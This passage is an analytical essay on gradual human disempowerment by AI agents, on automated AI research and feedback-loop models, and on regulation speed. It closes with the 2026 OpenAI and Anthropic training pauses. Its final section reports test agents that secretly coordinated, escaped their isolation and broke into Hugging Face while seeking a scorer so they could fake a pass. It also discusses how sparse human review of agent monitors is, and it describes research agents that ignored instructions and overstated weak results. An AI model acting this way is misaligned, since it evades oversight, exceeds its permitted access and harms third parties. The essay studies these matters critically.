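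|---|---|---|
| Labour income | 60 | 20 |
| Tax on labour | 18 | 6 |
| Capital income | 40 | 80 |
| Tax on capital | 6 | 12 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 18 |
| Labour's part of revenue | 75% | 33% |

The government loses a quarter of its revenue, and most of what remains comes from the owners of capital. It also has less financial reason to pay for schooling. Suppose $20,000 of schooling raises a pupil's later pay by $2,000 a year, which brings the treasury $600 a year. If agents cut that gain in pay to a third, the treasury gets only $200. Spending the same $20,000 on subsidies for a data centre that earned $2,000 a year would bring in $300, which is less than schooling used to bring in but more than it does now.

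The example holds the size of the economy fixed, which is unrealistic. If income grew by a third, revenue would be back at 24, and if income tripled, the government would collect 54, including as much from labour as at the start. Even without growth, the government could keep its revenue at 24 by taxing capital at 22.5 percent, if capital didn't leave the country. The example leaves out sales taxes and the pension funds through which workers own some of the capital. It also can't show that governments listen to people in proportion to the tax they pay, since few politicians ignore pensioners, who pay fairly little tax on work.

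Taxes can also speed up the shift from labour to capital, as in the earlier example where payroll tax made an agent cheaper than a clerk. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) reviews research finding that existing tax codes significantly favour capital.

The army and police matter for a different reason, which is that their members can refuse orders. In August 1991 a KGB special forces unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. A government with autonomous drones would have less to fear from refusals. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes an older example from the political scientists McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and power became concentrated. Ironworking later made it possible to arm much of the population, and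 power spread out again. On this account, people's political influence depends partly on how many of them an army needs.

People could also lose influence more slowly, through the law. If agents draft the rules, apply them and judge disputes, the law could become too complicated for people to follow or contest on their own. A citizen could still appeal against a decision, but she would need an agent to explain it.

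### How a loss in one area spreads

People have often used one kind of influence to make up for a lack of another. Factory workers with little economic power won laws on hours and safety by voting and protesting. Kulveit and colleagues think this will be harder when people's economic, political and cultural influence all weaken at the same time.

Suppose a government proposes a heavy tax on agents to support displaced workers. The companies that own the agents have grown rich from them and can spend some of that money on lobbying and persuading the public. Their message reaches people through feeds and assistants that similar companies run. If the tax fails, the companies replace more workers and have more to spend against the next proposal. Each company only has to look after its own business for this to happen. Even if a state passed the tax, other states might attract its companies by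 taxing them less.

The mechanism is plausible, but the theory doesn't show how strong it is. Mass unemployment could also increase people's influence, since it would give politicians a popular cause long before most people had lost their jobs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. Unrest, war or a financial crash could stop the investment that further automation depends on. That could give people time to recover some influence, although a government might equally respond to unrest by relying more on machines.

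### What happened in states that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their income without taxing people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on rents from a resource such as oil. Many economists think that abundant resources tend to bring a "resource curse" of slower growth, more poverty and worse government. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect, which they call the intelligence curse. They argue that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will lose their incentive to invest in people. For example, many parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have little reason to pay for schools.

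In the tax example, capital's share of government revenue rises from 25 to 67 percent. Drago and Laine put oil's share at about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. The hypothetical government would therefore rely on capital almost as much as Saudi Arabia relies on oil, though its revenue would come from many industries.

The records of these states vary enormously. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept most of the money, they fell from 263 to 109. *Position: Token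 Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Oman and Saudi Arabia among states where most citizens live in abject poverty, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the figures for Oman.

Norway did better still. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and the country remains a democracy. Drago and Laine attribute this to the strong institutions that Norway had before it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

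Some researchers doubt that oil harms democracy. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, instead of comparing different countries at one moment, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and started keeping most of the profits. If they are right, it matters a great deal who receives the income from AI.

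The oil states show that a government may neglect people whose work it doesn't need, but doesn't always. Norway seems the closest precedent for a country that is democratic when agents arrive, and it is encouraging. But Norway still needs people to drill, teach, police and fight, and its companies outside the oil industry employ most of its workers. No oil state shows what happens when a government can do without people in nearly every role.

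The precedent is worse for autocracies. Eibl and Hertog found that Gulf rulers built welfare states when they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would restrain rulers with advanced AI, because surveillance could detect most threats early and drones could defeat an uprising. They add that a ruler who makes concessions under pressure can later reverse them. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse, and warn that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's.

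### The cost of going back

A country that noticed it was losing influence could try to put people back to work and rely less on agents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and any realistic means of restoring it. People could still be numerous and prosperous under this definition.

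People would probably lose their skills first. If 4 percent of the experienced people in an occupation leave each year and nobody joins, a third will be gone after ten years and more than half after twenty. Those who remain are the only people who can teach beginners. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* that institutions delegate more to AI because people are slower, and that people then lose their abilities through lack of practice, which makes them less able to resist further delegation.

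Workplaces would also adapt to agents. A wholesaler whose agents negotiate with its suppliers' agents through the night may have no forms, screens or office hours that a clerk could use. Even if it hired clerks again, its suppliers might no longer employ anyone the clerks could call. As with the car, replacing the agents would mean changing everything that had grown up around them.

Money could be the hardest obstacle, because the people who had lost influence might depend on the agents for their income. Suppose the country in the tax example bans agents, and capital income falls at once from 80 to 40, while wages need ten years to recover. Tax revenue would fall by a third, from 18 to 12, just when the government has to retrain much of the population. People who live on state payments, or on pensions invested heavily in AI shares, would face a cut. Many voters might prefer to keep the agents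 to protect their income, even if they wished the country had never started using them. Sharing the gains more generously would give more people a reason to vote that way.

All of this is reasoning, with little direct evidence yet of skills lost to AI on that scale. Dependence doesn't have to end in a loss of control, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out. Modern societies couldn't give up electricity, but they still regulate power companies, set prices and decide where to build the plants. People might likewise keep control by redirecting the agents without removing them. That would be easier than doing without them, but people would need enough political power to insist on it.

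### Votes and ownership without work

Critics of the theory point out that people have sources of power besides work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability for AI agents, observes that someone will receive the returns from automation, and that a government could direct some of those returns to the people who lose their jobs. People will still elect representatives and regulate AI.

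Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes are the deliberate kind of influence in their second claim, and that this kind has always been backed by the other, which comes from being needed. A government that ignores an election today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and mutinous soldiers. If it needed none of these people, only habit, law and the consciences of officials would restrain it. Those restraints matter, and they have held in Norway. But the prospect of relying on them alone is a good reason to settle how to share the gains while governments still depend on workers. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues for passing its proposed tax on AI use early for this reason.

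People could also live on what they own. One critic in the LessWrong discussion expected AI-run companies to return most of their profits to shareholders, as companies do now, and asked how shareholders would then lose their purchasing power. One of the paper's authors replied that owners may have little idea what their companies are doing. The critic accepted this but said that companies still serve their shareholders' interests fairly well.

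Ownership is a weaker protection for people who own little. At a return of 5 percent, somebody would need $1 million in savings to replace a wage of $50,000. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which the total supply of labour is fixed and, when AI takes over the work, people who are already rich capture more of the AI labour. A number, λ, sets how much more. Suppose, for example, that each person's share is proportional to wealth raised to the power λ. Someone ten times as rich as her neighbour then gets the same share when λ is 0, ten times as much when it is 1, and a hundred times as much when it is 2. According to the paper, λ may be significantly greater than 1, because control over AI systems may concentrate among the wealthiest. The fixed supply, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation, makes competition for AI labour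 harsher than it would be if people could build more AI workers.

Governments could instead give every citizen shares. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* describes one such proposal, Julian Le Grand's universal basic capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares many such policies in three situations: AI as a tool, AI that does some essential tasks alone, and AI that does all of them. The order matters politically because in the first situation most voters still do work that an employer or a government needs.

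### Agents that obey their owners

Several critics think that obedient agents would solve most of the problem. If everybody had a capable agent that acted only to serve its user, people would see disempowerment coming and have expert help in preventing it. For example, an agent might warn a town that its council was becoming irrelevant and then help the residents organise.

Commenters in the LessWrong discussion question whether people's wishes are consistent. Someone may want to keep her influence over the long run, but also want to avoid upsetting her neighbours this week or thinking about politics at all. An agent that respects the second set of wishes obeys her perfectly while she loses influence. If it pushes her towards the wiser choice, it has started to manage her. Kulveit and colleagues also stress that many agents will serve companies and ministries, and an agent that faithfully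 serves a ministry may do nothing for the citizens the ministry governs.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) tries to measure what happens to a single person who relies on an AI adviser. Its index takes what the person could have achieved alone and subtracts what she can now expect to achieve with the adviser, judging both by the goals she had at the start:

disempowerment = value attainable alone at the start − expected value with the adviser

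If a person could have reached 70 on some scale alone but now expects 60 with an adviser, her disempowerment is 10. With a good adviser, the number would be negative. The paper shows that as the adviser's influence grows, the result she can guarantee through her own choices, whatever the advice, can shrink even though her goals stay the same. She may therefore be better off most of the time but less able to protect herself if the advice turns bad. The model leaves out advisers that change what she wants, an effect that would be harder to detect.

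### Whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad

In a January 2025 comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, argued that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good. He compared it to European aristocrats' loss of relative power during the industrial revolution, when many of them didn't become poorer and most other people gained. In his view, people could similarly become richer by trading with AI systems that had different goals. He added that AI systems may deserve moral consideration, in which case their gains would count too.

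Ian Turner, another commenter, asked what people would have left to trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that they would own land, businesses and investments, as retired people do, and that the law would protect them. He pointed out that any individual today is far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet most people don't live in fear of society. Turner replied that chimpanzees could never have made a law that kept humans out of their forests. He also thought that AI systems would manage capital better than people and eventually own all of it.

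Turner's last point depends on how much people spend. Suppose AI systems own 1 percent of all wealth and reinvest everything at 7 percent a year, while people own the other 99 percent but spend so much that their wealth grows by only 2 percent a year. AI systems would own as much as people after about 96 years. People could slow this down by letting AI manage their money, saving more or taxing large fortunes. The process can't start unless the law lets AI systems own property, which it currently doesn't.

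The comparison with retired people is weaker than it looks. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to be old, and pensioners vote in large numbers. AI systems would lack the first reason to support people who don't work, since they don't expect to become human. Barnett himself also warns that wages might crash below subsistence, which suggests that many people would need income from property long before they had saved enough.

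A related objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that handing decisions to AI could be an improvement, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-designed AI might carry out their wishes better than their current leaders do. It also suggests that society could deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they appear, whereas after a sudden seizure of power it may be too late to respond. That is fair for early problems such as unemployment, which show up in monthly statistics. It is less convincing for lost skills or a weakened press, because the first sign of either might be that people failed to respond to some other problem.

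### A few people in control

Many sceptics accept that most people could lose power but think that other people would gain it. A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another LessWrong discussion, names Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger among those who think the problem is real but wouldn't threaten humanity's existence by itself. In the discussion of the paper, one critic asks for one plausible story in which power ends up with AI systems that nobody wants, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. The critic also asks why, if politicians let voters starve while companies built monuments for machines, a rival wouldn't win by promising to stop this.

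The author who replied agreed with much of this and admitted that the paper says too little about how gradual disempowerment relates to a takeover. He could still imagine serious disempowerment without a world war or any AI seizing power. He expected the denial of legal rights to AI systems to be the first of the critic's safeguards to weaken.

Drago and Laine are alarmed by concentrated power. In their better outcome, the world resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, where everybody lives comfortably but nobody without capital can move up. In a worse one, the people who owned AI when it replaced labour become a permanent aristocracy, and no newcomer can challenge them because money buys all the talent there is.

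Most people would lose their say under either theory, so the two outcomes would feel much the same to them. The theories differ over whether anyone could still change course. A single owner of all the agents could stop them at once if he wanted to. Several competing owners might each be richer than any government, yet be as unable to slow down as the ten wholesalers were to keep their clerks.

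## AI systems that do AI research

Replacing AI researchers with agents would affect the speed of technological progress itself, because those agents would design the next generation of agents, which would be different and might arrive sooner. Replacing every clerk at a wholesaler would change the firm but have little effect on the agents on sale the following year. The speed of progress matters for most attempts at control. For example, a government that needs two years to agree on a rule has less influence over a technology that changes completely in one year.

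Replacing researchers with agents could also change the direction of progress. Researchers choose which problems to work on, notice results that look wrong and sometimes refuse to continue. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives in a race to self-improving AI. Anthropic's head of alignment science (the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) publicly agreed with him. Such warnings carry weight because they come from people the company needs, who see the work up close. A company that used agents for its research would employ fewer such people.

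### What the companies report

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's research AI does. The index rates research and engineering tasks on a scale from Epoch AI. Raj explains the scale's levels in *AI is now building AI*. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, it "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it works without human involvement.

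By Anthropic's measure, Claude led under 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. It collaborated or led in more than 90 percent, but was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

"Leads" is slightly misleading, since a person still chooses the task. A system at AL4 is roughly an autonomous agent, and one at AL3 is closer to an assisting tool. The index can also jump without an equal jump in ability. If most tasks were just below the line between the two levels in February, a modest improvement could have moved many of them across it. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

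Eleven days earlier, OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration* (2026), announcing that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at list prices, and agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

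Running time is a poor measure of research because it counts eight hours spent on a dead end as a full day. OpenAI also found that agents' success rates on tasks set by researchers generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to step in at least once. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

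Both companies sell the systems they describe, and outsiders have criticized such evidence before. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument about the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too coarse to show much. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

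Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the amount of code merged at Anthropic to estimate the speedup. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa put this figure into several economic models, and in all of them each researcher's total output had more than doubled. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful when agents write most of the lines. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

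### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Most tests of automated research give an agent a number to improve, such as the time needed to train a small model, and agents do well at this. They have also become good at repeating other people's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Neither ability shows that an agent can decide which questions are worth researching.

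In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, further credit for experiments, and web access. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then reviewed the agent's paper.

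The agents did all the engineering without help, and the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, so a lack of ideas at the start wasn't the problem. They went wrong afterwards:

- They tested their ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and then presented weak negative results as real findings.
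- They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.
- They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never once recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that people later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.
- They spent less than half of their credit for AI models and stopped with hours to spare, although their papers did not meet their own standard.
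- They ignored explicit instructions, including the limit on length.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and nearly all the same failures appeared.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the researchers behind the test, had already argued that AI would spread slowly. Still, scores of 2 and 1 aren't borderline. The result is compatible with OpenAI's claim, since its "intern" does well-defined tasks and these questions were open-ended. The result suggests that in mid-2026 agents could do much of the work of AI research but were poor at judging its quality. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some.

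### A model of the feedback

If agents eventually learn to do all of AI research, they could build better AI, which could then build better AI still. Whether this makes progress explode depends on how quickly the remaining ideas become harder to find.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of invention by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, a developer needs half as much compute to train a model of the same ability. Let L be research effort. Then

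improvement in A per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The number λ is the return to effort. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles progress. The number β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of A is L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed human staff, L stays the same, so growth slows as A rises. If β is 0.8, each doubling of A takes 1.74 (2^0.8) times as long as the one before, and a company must keep hiring to maintain its pace.

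If agents do all the research, L rises in step with A, because more efficient software gets more research out of the same chips. The growth rate then becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Suppose λ is 1, so that each doubling of A doubles the effective research effort. If β is 0.8, the next doubling requires only 1.74 times as much effort as the last, so it takes about 13 percent less time. If β is 1.25, it requires 2.38 times as much effort and takes about 19 percent longer, so progress slows even though no human researcher is holding it up.

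Research also requires compute for experiments, and better software doesn't create more chips. Suppose research effort depends equally on A and a fixed stock of experimental compute, each with a weight of 0.5. Doubling A then raises effort by a factor of 1.41 (2^0.5). In the case where progress was speeding up, the next doubling still requires 1.74 times as much research effort, so it takes 23 percent longer than the last one.

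The table shows how many months each doubling would take if the first took a year.

| Doubling of A | β = 0.8, agents alone | β = 1.25, agents alone | β = 0.8, experiments need fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| 3rd | 9.1 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| 4th | 7.9 | 20.2 | 22.4 |
| 5th | 6.9 | 24.0 | 27.6 |
| All five | 46 | 87 | 95 |

If growth continued as in the first case, A would become infinite in less than eight years, which economists call an intelligence explosion. Physical limits would stop this growth long before then, but a great deal could happen first.

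In the third case, the pace stays steady if compute for experiments grows by about 52 percent with each doubling of A. Cunningham and colleagues use one estimate that software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, which means compute would have to nearly double each year to keep the pace steady. They cite another estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate progress would accelerate, but only while people kept building the chip factories and power stations to support it.

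Nobody knows how much AI research depends on compute relative to researchers' work. Cunningham and colleagues report one inconclusive attempt to measure how well researchers' work can substitute for compute. They also cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 percent of its research compute on experiments and 10 percent on the final training of its models, which suggests that experiments matter a lot.

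### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The model can be roughly checked against data. If effort and efficiency have both tripled each year, the ratio of λ to β is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues choose this calibration, which is almost exactly on the boundary between the first two cases (ratios of 1.25 and 0.8). Other estimates of efficiency growth in their review range from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training the largest models, to tenfold for the whole process. With the same growth in effort, the ratio would be between 0.8 and 2.1. So the data don't show whether fully automated research would speed up or slow down.

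They are more informative about the present, when AI does only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would accelerate if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On past data, a 1 percent gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, that 0.065-point gain must make research at least 1 percent more productive, or about 15 percent for each full point.

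The actual gain appears to be about 9 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff thought that Claude made them four times as productive, which is equivalent to 9 percent a point compounded over 16 points. They would have had to become about nine times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even four is very likely too high, but the benefit per point seems to be growing, so they don't rule out that the loop will soon sustain itself.

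An acceleration could also stay narrow. Agents improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster, and much more slowly at tasks where judging a result takes months. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute. If agents make one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, and even if they eliminate that process's compute use, the total falls only to 50. Progress would speed up and then stall until agents got better at the other process. AI might likewise become very good at software and mathematics while barely improving at negotiating with suppliers. In that case, automated AI research would affect most jobs less than one would expect from the speed of the acceleration.

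It may be hard to tell from outside when a self-sustaining loop has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round of development. The number can pass 1 while progress still looks ordinary, just as an epidemic can be growing while cases are few. Progress can also be very fast while the number is below 1, for instance because a company has bought a lot of chips.

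Progress does seem to have sped up. In November 2026 METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the difference, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

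The doubling is uncertain. Based only on the models Anthropic has released, one could argue that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz accepts that this reading was reasonable until METR added unreleased models to the data, which raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Few outsiders can check the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

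METR's finding is compatible with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which held staff and compute constant, because neither has been constant at Anthropic. A single, lasting doubling of the pace is also different from repeated doubling. For example, if effort depends on AI with a weight of 0.5, researchers who became four times as productive would double the pace of progress, but the pace would then slow again unless compute grew. The finding shows that research can speed up considerably while people still choose the questions. Rejected conference papers are therefore only limited reassurance, because an agent that can't do original research may still save months of work for someone who can.

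### How long a law takes

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in the several years that Congress may need to act. He thinks even the latest government measures are at least a year behind.

Amodei uses Collingridge's dilemma to defend his company's earlier caution about detailed regulation. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody could say exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, including SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. These laws also suited a company that wanted to keep developing AI, though Amodei now asks for much stricter ones.

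These two laws moved quickly by the standards of legislation, and their timing can be compared with that of the models.

| Interval | Months |
|---|---|
| SB 53, from introduction to force (January 2025 to January 2026) | 12 |
| RAISE Act, from introduction to force (March 2025 to January 2027) | 22 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (August 2025 to September 2026) | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5.5 (February to September 2026) | 7 |
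| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, from under 1 to 26 percent (February to August 2026) | 6 |

California took longer than the table suggests. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill that the legislature passed in 2024, and counting from that bill's introduction, the state needed almost two years. New York's legislators introduced the RAISE Act a month after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Before the act takes effect, Anthropic will have released models that score at least 16 points higher on Epoch's index. If the time between model generations also shrank as in the first column of the earlier table, it would halve after five doublings of A, and a law that now takes two generations would take four.

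A legislature doesn't have to pass a new law for each model. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, would also apply to next year's models. Aviation authorities approve new aircraft under standing rules, and Amodei wants a similar system for AI, in which independent experts would test every model above a certain amount of compute and the government could block those that failed. One of the four risks they would test for is automated research that makes the other three worse.

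A standing power to block releases would change how the speed of AI compares with the speed of law. If every new model must pass a four-month test before release, developers have to wait for the testers, however fast their agents work. Companies would then put pressure on the testers by complaining about the delay, as drug makers do. Amodei thinks drug approval, which he says takes seven to eight years, is too slow, and he expects AI to overload the system with new drug candidates.

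Rules about release also don't cover a developer's internal use of a model, which matters especially for research. A developer can use a new model to help build the next one before releasing it, and METR's estimate rose when it counted models that Anthropic had not released. A test just before release would therefore not affect most of the feedback loop. To influence the loop, regulators would have to cover models that companies use internally, and would need a way to know that those models exist.

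### Whether it is enough to set the priorities

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. If so, its researchers still make the decisions even though they have delegated the labour to AI, and one could conclude that they have not lost any important control.

That is fairly convincing for decisions about compute, because agents can't run without chips and somebody at the company decides which projects get them. In the model, a fixed supply of compute was enough to make an accelerating loop slow down, even though agents did all the thinking. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic similarly expects that if models could fully improve themselves, the available compute would almost entirely determine the pace, and people would move into oversight and checking. Whoever allocates the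 compute could still slow progress.

Judging results is harder to keep under human control, because agents don't reduce the time people need to do it. Suppose ten senior researchers can each properly examine two results a week. If their agents produce 20 results a week, the researchers can check them all. If the agents produce 80, the researchers can check only a quarter and must judge the rest from summaries, which agents will probably have written. The researchers still have the authority to approve results, but they know less about what they are approving. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

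Anthropic's figures suggest that people now review very little of what its AI agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any moment on its most-used internal platform. Raj reports that an automatic monitor checked every action before it was carried out and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to people. Business Today puts the flagging rate at one or two per thousand, so people saw roughly one in every one to two million transcripts by this route. That may be adequate if the monitors are good, but people are mostly relying on one set of AI systems to monitor another, and they can't read enough transcripts themselves to check whether the monitors are reliable.

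Companies may also have reasons to let AI agents set research priorities. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with people's, and Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. The comparison is Anthropic's own, and the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found suggest that agents still choose badly over a whole project. If the advantage is real and grows, though, a research director who overrules the agents will usually be wrong, and a rival that lets them decide will move faster. This competitive pressure, which is one step of the broader argument, could lead people to rarely use their right to set priorities, even if they keep it.

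In late 2026, people at the frontier developers still controlled whether and when research went ahead, but they knew less and less about its details. The ability to stop research matters most when someone knows of a reason to stop. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, Axios reported. At least some of the people who could stop the research therefore thought they might soon need to.

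The few executives who decide how to use their companies' chips have control over the technology. Voters and legislators have control only if they can influence those executives, and to do that they need to know what is happening. At present they depend on what the companies choose to publish. Anthropic plans to give several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, which would help. METR had unusually deep access for its investigation, but it was free to publish only its overall conclusions about risk and a minority of its reasons for them.

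## The OpenAI and Anthropic training pauses of 2026

The executives of an AI company can stop its research by cutting off its access to chips, if they learn of a problem in time and are willing to accept the delay. Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work more than once, mostly after their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The companies' leaders made these decisions without being ordered to by any government. The pauses are therefore fairly direct evidence of whether developers can and will stop their own systems.

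### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran without some of the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its products. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but many of them found ways to exchange messages and get online. For about three days they attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

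Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, studied the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted about 1,200 agents that sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had received an impossible task by mistake. They were mainly looking for information about the test's automatic scorer, which might have helped them fake a pass. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Most joined it anyway, though some refused.

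The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service, and the security team begins repairs |
| 8 July | OpenAI restarts its tests, and agents soon find another way to communicate |
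| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Someone at OpenAI had therefore seen the signs about eight weeks before the company understood them. The leaders who handled the outage in early July didn't know that agents had been using the service to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings. Hugging Face did better. It caught and contained the attack itself, and went to law enforcement without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

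OpenAI already had AI monitors reading the written reasoning of many models in training, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that the monitors it was using by late August would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so it is a poor guide to how well the monitors would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

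### What OpenAI stopped in the summer

Once it knew, OpenAI quickly stopped running its most capable models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. In its first statement, OpenAI acknowledged that the new controls would slow its research and said it was briefing its Safety and Security Committee on them.

OpenAI publicly disclosed a larger pause only on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts a task many times and is rewarded for good attempts. Staff used the time to strengthen research environments and extend monitoring. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources into safety work.

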